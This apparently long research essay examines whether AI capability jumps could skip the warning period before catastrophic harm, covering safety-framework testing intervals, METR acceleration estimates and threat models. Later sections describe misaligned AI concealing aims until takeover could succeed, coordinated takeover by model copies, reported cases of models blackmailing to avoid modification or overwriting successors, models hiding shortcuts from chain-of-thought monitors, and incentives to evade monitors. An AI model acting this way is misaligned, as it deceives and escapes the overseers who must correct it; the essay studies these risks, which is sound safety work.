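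The guarantee fails if progress between two tests exceeds the interval. If a new training method produced a gain equivalent to a 36-fold increase in effective compute before the next test, that would be two sixfold steps at once, and by the model's formula a test would fall inside the buffer only half the time. Google also planned to pause further deployment or development, or to add other protections such as more precise tests, if a model set off the early warning before the safeguards were ready. A pause would give the company more time to respond, but only if the early warning had worked.

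Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps the principle that alert thresholds should flag when a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If fast progress makes the buffer before the critical level inadequate, the company may test more often or move the thresholds. It fully assesses a new frontier model before the first external release, and does the same for later versions if their capabilities have increased enough to undermine the earlier case for safety.

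A rule like this works only if someone notices the increase. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) raised this objection to a framework that describes its buffer in nearly the same words, and scored it 10% for evaluation frequency. The review argued that testing shouldn't depend on noticing jumps, because a jump may be too large for the safeguards to catch up by the time anyone notices it. Google partly meets the objection by running lighter checks on various versions of a model after each round of further training. These checks make someone more likely to notice a jump, but they can't reduce its size.

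Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies more on regularly scheduled reports than an earlier version did. The earlier version required full testing after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of fine-tuning, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025). The company now publishes a risk report every three to six months, in addition to the documents that accompany each new model. It also promises a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

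Reports issued at fixed intervals are separated by more progress when progress speeds up. Anthropic illustrates a doubling of the rate of progress with effective compute growing 81-fold per year instead of ninefold. Between two reports six months apart, effective compute would then grow ninefold instead of threefold. A schedule based on effective compute would adjust automatically, although equal increases in compute need not produce equal increases in dangerous capability.

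Some developers specify no testing interval. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that nine of twelve company policies included some rule about when or how often to test.

### Misuse, misalignment and internal use

Testing can make even a very large jump survivable if the danger comes from misuse. Suppose an AI model gains the ability to help amateurs build biological weapons, with no precursor. Barnett and Thiergart note that thorough testers might still discover this before release, and the developer could then add safeguards or keep the model to itself. The ability does little harm while nobody outside the company can use it. This depends on good security, because a thief who copied the model could use it whatever the developer decided about release.

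A misaligned system might escape before anyone releases it. In Barnett and Thiergart's example, it gets around the company's security during training or internal use and copies itself to a server that nobody monitors. A test after training could therefore come too late. The warning period ends when the dangerous system starts running, which may be months before its release. If developers used each system internally for three months first, the 1.25 years of notice in the faster schedule would shrink to one year for people outside the company, who would learn of the first failure only after the system that failed was released.

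Testers can also underestimate a system that already exists. On one cybersecurity test, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the weaknesses of a particular type. A different team then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software around a model that helps it carry out tasks, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it had several attempts. In the jump-size model, a system that testers placed at 3 might have been at 9 all along, or might get there as soon as someone wrote better scaffolding for it. This is one reason Barnett and Thiergart want red lines set much lower than they would need to be if tests were reliable.

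### Limits of the model

The least realistic part of the illustration is its single scale. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* stresses that AI capability includes many separate skills, and that signs of growing biological risk need not foreshadow a jump in hacking ability. Each danger would have its own V, M and X, and one system could be far below V for biology but past X for cyberattacks. More dangers mean more ways to miss a warning. If a jump of 12 units has a 17% chance of skipping the warning range for one danger, it has a 31% chance of skipping at least one of two independent ranges of the same width. But a small accident in one field might make people more careful in the others.

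V depends on people as well as on AI, because good records make failures visible earlier. If better monitoring moved V from 0 down to −10, a jump of 20, which skips the range half the time when V is 0, could never skip it. If monitoring were so poor that nobody could recognise a failure until capability reached 6, a jump of 8 would skip the range half the time, and any warning that did come would be from a system able to kill thousands.

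X is much harder to locate, because the only direct test would be the catastrophe itself. It also depends on circumstances outside the AI, such as how much equipment people let it control and how well they protect their computers. Anthropic writes that, even for the thresholds in its own policy, it can't yet give very specific detail in advance about which evaluations will show that a model has passed them. A modest error in estimating X can greatly change how much warning people get. If X were at 6 instead of 10, a jump of 8 would skip the warning range a quarter of the time instead of never. Steps of 2 units every six months would give only a year and a half of notice, so the two-year response that succeeded before would fail.

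Real jumps also vary in size, and capability can fall. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, one small Pythia model partly lost an ability late in training. Uneven jumps are a more serious problem because the average can be misleading. Suppose nine of every ten steps are 2 units and the tenth is 20. The average step is 3.8 units, which looks safe against a warning range of 10. But the large step covers 20 of every 38 units of progress, so there is a 53% chance that AI crosses V during that step, and half of those crossings also pass X. The overall chance of no warning is therefore 26%.

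## Whether AI capabilities advance in jumps that large

A capability jump removes the warning only if it is large compared with the warning range. Researchers measure the size of jumps in several ways, and an advance that is enormous by one measure can be ordinary by another.

### Years of progress, computing power and the calendar

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) searches the history of technology for sudden advances. It measures each jump by how many years of progress at the previous rate it delivered at once. If the best score on a test had been rising by 2 points a year and one invention raised it by 250, the jump would be 125 years. According to *Discover* magazine, AI Impacts calls a jump of more than 100 years large and one of more than 10 years moderate. The first nuclear weapons were a jump of about 6,000 years.

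An advance can also depart from the trend over calendar time while staying on the trend in computing power, as GPT-4 did. The newsletter Understanding AI compares models by their time horizon, the length of the software tasks they can complete, measured by how long a human programmer would need. The time horizon was about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and 4 minutes for GPT-4. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 the following March, so the time horizon doubled three times in four months. METR (2026) puts the usual doubling time between 2019 and 2025 at around seven months, so three doublings would usually have taken about 21 months.

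That was a jump relative to the time it took. But *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, cites estimates that GPT-4 took roughly ten times as much computing power to train as GPT-3.5, and that the computing power behind the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes 20 months, so relative to computing power GPT-4 was almost exactly on trend. The close match is partly luck, since nobody outside OpenAI knows how much computing power either model used.

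Progress can also look steady over time but jump when measured against computing power. Suppose a chip shortage stopped computing power from growing for a year, but a new training method kept scores rising at the usual speed. A graph of scores over time would show the usual trend, while a graph of scores against computing power would show a vertical line.

### How often other technologies have jumped

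Grace (2020) summarised the AI Impacts search after it had covered 37 technological trends, and reported ten events that caused large jumps and five that caused jumps of between ten and a hundred years. These counts include only robust jumps, which don't depend much on how researchers analyse the data. AI Impacts lists 53 other events that caused smaller or less robust jumps.

Ten large jumps in 37 trends may sound like a lot, but the sample was not random. *a prior for technological discontinuities*, a post on LessWrong, points out that the researchers began with technologies that somebody had already suggested might be discontinuous. The post's author looked at 50 technologies, found big jumps in 12 of them, and guessed that a third of those would survive closer study. That would leave four in 50, which the author thought might still be too high. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous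 progress around the development of AGI* also calls the default chance of a particular jump quite low. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the mental work people do.)

This low rate is less reassuring for AI than for slower technologies, because AI advances so much in ten years. At the start of 2026, the best model METR had measured could complete tasks of about five hours. If that length doubles every seven months, a jump equal to three years of progress would have taken it to tasks of about a month of full-time work, and AI Impacts would not have counted that jump as even moderate. A ten-year jump would have taken it to tasks of about 360 years of full-time work. The history of technology is therefore good evidence against leaps of that size, but much weaker evidence against the smaller leaps that could cross a narrow warning range.

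AI Impacts' estimate also excludes jumps that occur when a measure first rises from zero. An AI's first success at copying itself to computers that nobody can shut down would be such a jump.

*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, an essay from the same debate, explains why some technologies jump and others don't. Early guns were worse than crossbows. The arquebus was easier to use and did more damage, but it was slower and less accurate. Muskets and rifles followed, so progress was roughly continuous even though many individual inventions were sudden. Powered flight arrived abruptly, mainly because so few people were working on it that the Wright brothers could make several breakthroughs in a row, but also because there are few useful stages between not flying and flying. Nuclear weapons jumped for a physical reason, since a chain reaction doesn't occur at all until many separate breakthroughs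 come together.

Aircraft capabilities jumped because little effort had gone into them before. AI is unlikely to jump for that reason, since thousands of researchers and billions of dollars now go into it. The essay concludes that anyone who expects a jump must think AI resembles nuclear weapons, or that one big breakthrough will produce nearly all the gain.

### The case for approximate continuity

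Shah and colleagues base Google DeepMind's approach to safety partly on "approximate continuity", the assumption that general AI capabilities rise fairly smoothly and predictably with computing power, data and research effort, without large jumps relative to those inputs. If this is right, developers can test their safety methods on each generation of models and prepare for the next few, instead of having to prepare for an AI of unlimited power.

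The assumption allows for some sudden improvements. Shah and colleagues think developers can cope with them if they are rare, if each affects only a narrow skill, and if none takes a model from complete inability to reliable success in one step. A model that suddenly became excellent at finding software flaws, for example, might still be too poor at planning to carry out a whole attack.

The paper's first argument is that large jumps are rare in technologies that many people are trying to improve. Researchers divide the work into smaller problems, and a breakthrough on one rarely improves the whole technology much, because the unsolved problems still limit it. Researchers also tend to solve the easy problems first, which makes sudden leaps harder later. The paper cites AI Impacts' historical survey in support. This reasoning applies best to qualities that developers are working to improve.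 Few people are trying to make models better at evading their monitors, so the argument gives less reason to expect that ability to grow smoothly.

The second argument comes from AI itself. One study that the paper cites predicted how models with ten times more computing power would score on broad collections of tests, with errors of up to 20 percentage points. Another used models with a twentieth of the computing power to predict average performance on 17 tasks to within one point. A third found that a single factor underlying scores on eight standard benchmarks rose smoothly as computing power grew 100,000-fold. These results are good evidence against large jumps in average ability. The 20-point error is less reassuring, because a model forecast to score 60% could score 40% or 80%.

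### No promise about calendar time

Approximate continuity does not limit how fast AI can improve in a given month. Shah and colleagues think there is a significant chance of a large jump over calendar time if AI becomes an expert at AI research. That jump would still fit approximate continuity, which is relative to inputs such as research effort, because millions of AI systems doing research would add a great deal of that effort.

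The paper uses a simple growth equation to show how this could happen. Let A be the efficiency of AI software. If AI does all the research and the stock of computers is fixed, research effort grows in proportion to A, and

dA/dt = k × A^(λ − β + 1)

where k is a constant, λ measures how strongly extra research effort speeds up progress, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If λ is larger than β, each doubling of A takes less time than the last one, and growth becomes explosive. If λ is smaller, each doubling takes longer and progress slows.

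Nobody knows which is true of frontier AI. In computer chess, which has the best data, Erdil and colleagues estimated λ/β at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so the estimate is consistent with a value of 1. Their median estimates for computer vision and several other fields were above 1, but the differences were not statistically significant. The equation also leaves out the need for experiments, which would slow the process, and growth in computing power, which would speed it up.

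Google DeepMind's answer to a sudden acceleration is to have AI do much of the safety work, so that safety research speeds up along with everything else. This would help with the parts of a response that AI can do. For example, engineers could have it read millions of logs overnight, but a parliament would still need months to pass a law.

### Sudden gains on single tasks

Averages can hide abrupt changes. Wei and colleagues, whose work Shah and colleagues discuss, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

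Shah and colleagues searched the research on emergence and found only a few cases in which a model went from chance performance to more than 90% accuracy. These included GPT-3 on a set of mathematical word problems and GPT-4 on Hindsight Neglect, a task from a competition to find things that larger models do worse. Both gains came with at least roughly ten times more computing power, and tests of models in between might have shown a more gradual rise. On most tasks with reported emergence, the jump was no more than 50 percentage points.

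Schaeffer and colleagues argued that most of these jumps come from how researchers score tests. Many tests give credit only when the whole answer is right. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and a model has the same independent chance of getting each one right.

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
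| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

If a test gives credit for a long answer only when every token is correct, a model whose per-token accuracy rises steadily from 60% to 80% appears to have learned almost nothing, and then the rise to 99% seems to bring the whole ability. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the trends became smoother and more predictable when they gave partial credit.

This explains the jumps on tests, but it doesn't make them harmless. A cyberattack with ten necessary steps also succeeds only if every step does, so its victims would care about the all-or-nothing score. Shah and colleagues concede this and add that researchers may know which smooth measure to look at only after the sudden ability has appeared.

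They also argue that the worst harms require long plans, which take reliable performance to carry out, so a jump to moderate reliability would usually leave time to react. That depends on whether an attacker can keep trying after a failure. An attacker with an 11% chance of success has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent tries. If the first failed attempt alerted people, a misaligned AI would need a much higher than 11% chance of succeeding on its first try.

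### Thresholds

In a threshold effect, a small gain in ability makes a new kind of action possible. Suppose an AI can steal passwords, write software and move files, but can't escape because it always fails to rent a server under a false name. A slight improvement at renting servers would let it escape, although its average score across all its skills would hardly change.

Shah and colleagues find threshold effects the most convincing argument for future jumps. One of their examples is prompting a model to produce a chain of thought before it answers. The technique beats direct answers only in models above a certain size, but average performance with it improves smoothly as models grow. They expect thresholds to have minimal impact, because other technologies also have thresholds but rarely progress in leaps.

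Their reply is convincing for average capability. It is less convincing for a particular danger, because it assumes that when one skill suddenly improves, a model's other weaknesses will still hold it back. That assumption fails when the skill that improves was the last weakness. AI Impacts judged the arguments that AI differs from other technologies "uncompelling, but not decisively so", which seems about right here.

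The most discussed threshold is the point at which AI can improve itself. In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued that once an AI redesigns its own thinking, progress should either die out quickly or explode. He also argued that general intelligence might have a critical threshold, because humans are far more capable than chimpanzees despite sharing 95% of their DNA. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* replies that evolution had mostly selected for other traits, and that intelligence grew rapidly during the brief period when evolution selected for it. The essay also predicts that AI will speed up research a little before it speeds it up enormously, so progress would accelerate steadily instead of changing suddenly when AI reaches human level.

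### The pace in 2026

The evidence from 2026 fits a gradual start to self-improvement fairly well. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises a study in which METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff between August and October. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Yet AI still couldn't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, so it was speeding up research well before it could do research alone.

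The public part of the estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. Outsiders can't check much of the rest. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

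If the estimate is right, Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two on the earlier trend. It gained that extra year of progress gradually, over many models, so its progress sped up without a jump.

However, the acceleration did depart from the trend in computing power, because METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. It is harder to tell whether progress also outpaced research effort. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much extra effort the speed-up would have taken. Capability depends on training compute and on better algorithms. If algorithms had supplied half of the earlier progress, they would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate without faster growth in compute. If they had supplied two-thirds, they would have to improve two and a half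 times as fast. Cotra uses a wider range of two to three times, because the size of the overall speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain. In a simple model where labour and experiments are equally important for finding better algorithms, labour has to speed up by the square of the algorithmic speed-up, or roughly four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten because ideas have been getting harder to find.

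By this estimate, research effort rose enormously and progress was still approximately continuous. But Cotra infers the effort from the progress, so the estimate can't also be evidence that the two rose in proportion. Cotra offers only one separate check, which is that Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

Google DeepMind found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at its own laboratory, according to a chapter heading in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate and that Gemini 4 Argon scored above this trend. The company credited the higher score to more computing power and organisational investment. On that account, Argon scored higher than expected for its date but not for its inputs. However, in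 an interview published in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a leader of the laboratory, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, The News International reported.

Measurements of public models also show faster progress. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's January 2026 update, estimates that time horizons grow tenfold a year, up from 3.3-fold, which means they double every three and a half months instead of every seven. METR warns that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks are in the test, and that it had measured human completion times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks.

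This uncertainty became clearer a month later. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, up from five for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released two and a half months earlier. At the old doubling rate, that gain would have taken nine months. But the 95% confidence interval for the new model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the gain over five hours could have been equivalent to anything from a few weeks of progress to more than two years. The test result was therefore consistent with both a trivial improvement and a large jump.

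METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original test, and others that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

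### The jump that outsiders experience

A developer can test a model many times during training and internal use, but the public sees only the versions it releases. Progress that looks gradual to the developer can therefore look like a jump to everyone else. Mowshowitz (2026) gives an example in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that capability jumped once, with the Mythos model, and that the rate of progress was otherwise unchanged. Including the internal models reported by METR shows a general acceleration instead.

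The size of the step also depends on which earlier model the new one is compared with. Gemini 4 Argon scored 53 on an index of many tests, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Google's previous model outside its cheaper Flash series, released more than seven months before, had scored 30. A customer who used only Google's top models therefore saw a jump of 23 points, but the gain was 12 points over the latest Flash model and zero over OpenAI's best model. A bank that had prepared its defences against Google's older models might have been unprepared for the new one, even though a government that followed the whole industry would have seen nothing unusual.

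Outsiders may also learn of a change in speed months late. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of a report that Anthropic wrote in August 2026. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than double. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below double and said the true figure could plausibly be higher than double. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the private indicators. The estimates in the two versions are close, but a reader of the public one would have had less reason to think that the time to respond had halved.

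Holding a model back gives the developer more time to test it, but fewer people look for problems. Shah and colleagues note that users together are likely to find abilities that a company has missed. A gradual release is a compromise. Google, for example, first gave Argon to selected users, who could report unexpected behaviour before millions of people had access.

Some sudden jumps in access surprise the developer as well. If someone outside the company finds a way to get better results from a model that is already public, every user can suddenly do things that the company's safety tests never covered. Shah and colleagues call this potentially destabilising. Because it needs no new model, it wouldn't appear on a graph of model releases, and it could happen even if training compute grew smoothly.

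### From capability to irreversible harm

The evidence suggests that AI's general ability does not usually leap far ahead of the computing power and research that go into it, though it can rise very quickly. In the model of jump size, this is a reason to think J, the step from one system to the next, is usually modest. The evidence can't settle whether J is smaller than the warning range, because none of these measurements shows where that range ends.

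A score of 53 on a general index doesn't correspond to any particular ability to do harm. The tests also cover some skills much better than others, because most use well-specified tasks, such as programming, whose answers a computer can check. Average scores may therefore understate how close models are to the point of irreversible harm if taking control from people mainly requires hacking, or overstate it if that requires shrewd judgement about how people will react.

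The point of irreversible harm also depends on security and on how much equipment people let AI control, so it can move without any change in benchmark scores. The same model might be harmless on an isolated computer but harmful with access to its developer's whole network.

Uncertainty about how capable an AI must be to cause a catastrophe can easily outweigh uncertainty about how fast capabilities advance. Suppose two researchers accept the same measurements and agree that time horizons double every three and a half months. One thinks an AI could permanently escape human control once it can complete tasks of 500 hours, while the other puts the threshold at 50,000 hours. Their dates for the catastrophe are almost two years apart.

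## How warnings can fail without a jump

If AI improves in small steps, the first misaligned systems should be weak, and people should notice and survive their failures. Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made this case in an interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). He reasoned that if misalignment is a real problem, gradual progress should let people see AI systems pursuing the wrong goals, or breaking down in unfamiliar conditions, well before such failures become catastrophic. Developers would then have time to look for solutions, and they "presumably or hopefully" wouldn't keep building systems that failed so badly. He added that nobody had seen an example yet.

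Rohin Shah, who later led Google DeepMind's paper on approximate continuity, gave probabilities for a similar expectation in an online exchange that began in 2020. He estimated how likely people were to have seen a warning of a given severity, assuming that there would be no jump, that AI systems could already cause that much damage on purpose, and that nobody had yet solved misalignment in practice.

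| Severity of the warning | Shah's example | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Minor damage, mostly to trust | An AI assistant pretends it can't use a scheduling tool | 95% |
| Comparable to an ordinary crime | An AI that runs a company embezzles its money | 90% |
| Major damage and worldwide news | An AI blows up a building and hides the plan from its users | 60% |
| Failed attempt to take over the world | None given | 20% |

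These are rough personal estimates, and Shah found some of his own examples implausible. He expected warnings because people deceive one another all the time and get caught often enough that everybody knows it happens. He saw no reason to expect AI to be different, unless its capabilities jumped.

### Systems that wait

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, answered Shah with the example of a mutiny. A captain who distrusts the crew probably won't see a small, failed mutiny before a serious one, because sailors planning a mutiny keep quiet until enough of the others are on their side. The crew's strength and resentment can both grow gradually without the captain getting any warning.

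Kokotajlo distinguished the ability to take over the world, the ability to deceive people, and the ability to judge whether a takeover would succeed. All three might improve smoothly. But if AI becomes good at deception and at judging its chances before it can take over, it will make no attempt until it is likely to win, so the first attempt people see would probably succeed.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) makes a broader version of this argument. Carlsmith expects people to catch some weak systems seeking power, perhaps after deliberately provoking them in a contained environment. But as systems get better at predicting what people will detect, he expects fewer such warnings, whether or not alignment methods have improved. The period when people can see AIs seeking power might be very short or never happen, because an AI that understands why power is useful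 probably has most of what it needs to understand why it should avoid getting caught.

In the model of jump size, concealment narrows the warning range. Suppose failures become visible at 0 and irreversible at 10, but systems learn to hide their aims at 3. If developers release a system every six months and each is 2 units more capable than the last, at least one still lands between 0 and 3, so people get an early warning. The next 7 units of progress take 21 months and bring no visible failures. A developer who had retrained its models after the early failures would probably think the retraining had worked.

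The best reply is that AI systems have to learn deception like any other skill, so they should start out bad at it. Carlsmith agrees that crude systems would probably deceive crudely, much as children tell lies that adults easily spot. This has already happened. If Anyone Builds It lists laboratory cases in which models tried to blackmail people to avoid modification or tried to escape from their servers. A variant of OpenAI's o1 model lied and tried to overwrite its successor's weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. These cases count against the idea that AI will go directly from being honest to hiding its deception perfectly.

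The deceptions researchers have caught are weaker evidence about what happens later. Nobody can list the ones they missed, and Carlsmith points out that a person who catches a child's lies may not catch those of a much cleverer adult. Testing also becomes less informative if a system can detect that it is being tested. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano saying that AI systems can recognise tests and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants.

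Researchers can also miss a relevant skill because nobody has a test for it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought, which monitors often read. According to *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), nobody knew this when the model came out because the benchmark for that skill didn't exist. In October 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro still scored higher on it than all the newer models. So at least one skill useful for concealment does not rise steadily with general capability, which makes it hard to predict when the visible failures would stop.

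### The most overconfident system

A misaligned AI can't wait forever to attack, because its developer may replace it or another AI may act first. It has to guess when it is strong enough, and some systems will guess badly. A writer who expects many warnings simulated a thousand hostile AI systems that each needed ten years to prepare. Their guesses of how long they needed averaged ten years, with a standard deviation of two. In repeated runs, the first attack most often came after about 3.8 years, because the most overconfident system always moved first. In another version, developers released better and better systems over five years. Half of the first attacks came within 1.7 years, typically more than seven years too early.

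This is a good reason to think that a large and varied population of misaligned systems would reveal itself, but the simulation assumes that the systems guess independently. If ten systems guess independently and each is equally likely to guess too early or too late, the chance that none of them moves too early is about one in a thousand. If all ten are copies that share a single guess, the chance is one in two. The simulated systems also aimed for about an 80% chance of victory, and systems that required near certainty would wait longer.

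### Similar systems failing together

Evan Hubinger, who now works on alignment at Anthropic, had started the exchange by arguing that advanced AI systems are likely to be very similar. Many would be copies of the same model. Developers would train others by the same methods, or by adjusting an existing model, which he expected to leave its underlying goals mostly intact. An earlier misaligned system might help build its successors and influence their goals. So if the first advanced system is deceptive and its developers miss this during training, most of the others may be deceptive too. They could then all act at once, in a way people could not reverse.

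Shared goals would also remove one of the main reasons for a misaligned AI to act too soon. A system that expects to be replaced by one with different goals might try a plan that will probably fail, since it has nothing to lose. If its successor will have the same goals, the system can leave the attempt to that successor.

Shah thought this argument depended on an unstated jump, in which systems that could barely deceive anyone would soon be able to carry out a flawless joint takeover. He saw no reason why the arguments against a sudden jump in one system's capability should apply any less to a group of systems. Hubinger replied that his argument didn't require a jump, only systems that could coordinate and wait for the best moment.

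Hubinger seems right that joint action doesn't require a jump in capability. The damage a group of systems could do together might rise smoothly for years while the damage it actually does stays at zero. The group's behaviour could then change suddenly, and measurements showing smooth growth in ability would not rule this out. But Shah's objection still applies to coordination. If systems learn to coordinate gradually, they should do it badly at first, and a badly coordinated plan is easier to discover. To avoid giving any warning, they would also have to know that they were not yet good enough at coordinating.

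The two also disagreed about how similar the systems would be. Shah expected similar algorithms but different final training, because an AI that folds proteins needs different data from one that writes text. He added that humans still fail to cooperate, though they are built more alike than AI systems are likely to be. Even perfect copies could come into conflict if each wanted resources for itself. Hubinger thought that once a system was general enough, adapting it to a task would hardly change its goals. Neither had data on the goals of such systems, and the answer may depend on whether the world mostly runs copies of one model or has many competing models.

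The dispute was partly about what counts as a warning. Shah included deception that researchers find in a laboratory, if it could persuade experts. Hubinger counted only obvious real-world harm caused by a deployed model, and compared the difference to that between studying reactor meltdowns in a laboratory and having Chernobyl happen. He conceded that similarity between systems would not much affect the chance of laboratory discoveries. Shah agreed that an AI might take over the world without any earlier AI having tried and failed, though he didn't think this mattered much. He expected lesser deceptions to make people far more cautious, while Kokotajlo thought they would produce only a moderate response.

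Similarity between AI systems would make each failure more informative, a point that got little attention in the exchange. If researchers caught one copy of a model deceiving its users, they would have reason to suspect every copy, just as a faulty part in one airliner is reason to suspect every plane that has the same part. If systems were very different from one another, failures would be more frequent, but people would learn less from each one about the other systems.

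### Repairs that remove the sign

People may notice a failure and still be unable to fix it, because the problem may be hard. Carlsmith is more worried about repairs that stop the behaviour people saw but leave the underlying goal in place. If developers penalise a model for lying, they may teach it to avoid only the lies they would detect. The model may also learn from this training which lies those are.

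Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses this as a problem of incentives. In training, an AI agent earns reward for completing a task and loses some when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. In a simple version, breaking the rule earns the agent an extra reward g, the monitor catches the violation with probability p, and the penalty is c. Training favours breaking the rule when

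g > p × c

Suppose g is 10 and c is 50. A monitor that catches 30% of violations imposes an expected penalty of 15, so the agent does better by obeying. But if further training teaches the agent to evade the monitor, which then catches only 10%, the expected penalty falls to 5 and the agent does better by breaking the rules. The agent has become less safe although nobody changed the rules. Developers can improve the monitor, but Baum argues that this leads to a cat-and-mouse game in which even one loss may be too many. The analysis explains why a repair might fail this way, but it can't show how often one does.

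*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally affected the model's written reasoning too. The model used words related to cheating 61% less often, but the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The company's safety report, which Cheng quotes, gives more detail. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. During training, features typical of shortcuts became 26% more common in the model's solutions. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the change in how often it mentioned them.

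If those features track the number of shortcuts, the model took 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 it took at the start. The shortcuts it didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46, while those it did mention fell only from about 89 to 80. Anyone who judged the model by its vocabulary would have seen a large improvement, although it was cheating more.

The model still mentioned almost two-thirds of its shortcuts at the end of the run, and Google noticed the rest by comparing the reasoning with the solutions. Google cites the run as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The accident was therefore small, survivable and informative, much as Garfinkel would hope. But noticing the unmentioned shortcuts depended on having a second way to recognise them. Researchers can inspect a finished program for signs of cheating, but an AI that is waiting for a better opportunity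 may not have produced anything to inspect.

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat during complex tasks. If the report is right, repairs may be working, but detected cheating would also fall if the models had become better at hiding it. A check that played no part in the models' training would be more convincing, because the models would have had no chance to learn how to pass it.

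The most promising reply is to look for the part of training that causes the behaviour. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The researchers, who include staff from OpenAI and Anthropic, tested it on several training set-ups. If a developer could trace cheating to one badly designed reward, it could change that reward instead of punishing each instance of cheating it detected. This would be much closer to replacing a faulty part in an airliner. But researchers must detect a trait before they can explain why it has become more common, so the method would help least with a trait that the model hides well.

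### Safeguards that fall behind

A warning can also lose its value if safeguards improve, but more slowly than the systems they are meant to control. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, call the difference the capability–control gap:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

C_AI is the ability of AI systems to do things with serious consequences, and C_control is people's combined ability to understand, monitor, restrict and interrupt those systems. If C_AI grows faster than C_control, the gap widens, even if both grow smoothly.

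In an invented example, capability grows by 4 units a year and control by 3. The gap between them is now 2 units and will take four years to reach 6, the point at which control becomes inadequate. If developers release a new system every six months, each release widens the gap by only half a unit, so no single release looks like the one that made control inadequate. Developers may repair every fault they find while the gap keeps widening, because each repair is for a system that they have already replaced.

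Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that this proves little. Nobody has a scale for measuring either quantity. A widening gap may still leave an adequate margin, and a gap that has stopped growing may already be too wide. They also compare the usual time between important changes to AI systems with the time needed to assess and respond to one. Safeguards may still hold even if changes come faster than responses, because existing restrictions may cover a change or the developer may postpone it.

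Warnings are most at risk when monitoring falls behind. A human reviewer needs good evidence, enough time to read it, and the authority and means to stop an action. An engineer who approves twenty of an agent's actions a day can think about each one. If the agent starts taking two thousand actions a day, the engineer may approve them in batches, and the company can still truthfully say that a human approves everything. Oversight can also weaken when capability hasn't changed, for example if someone connects an AI to new tools after safety testing ends.

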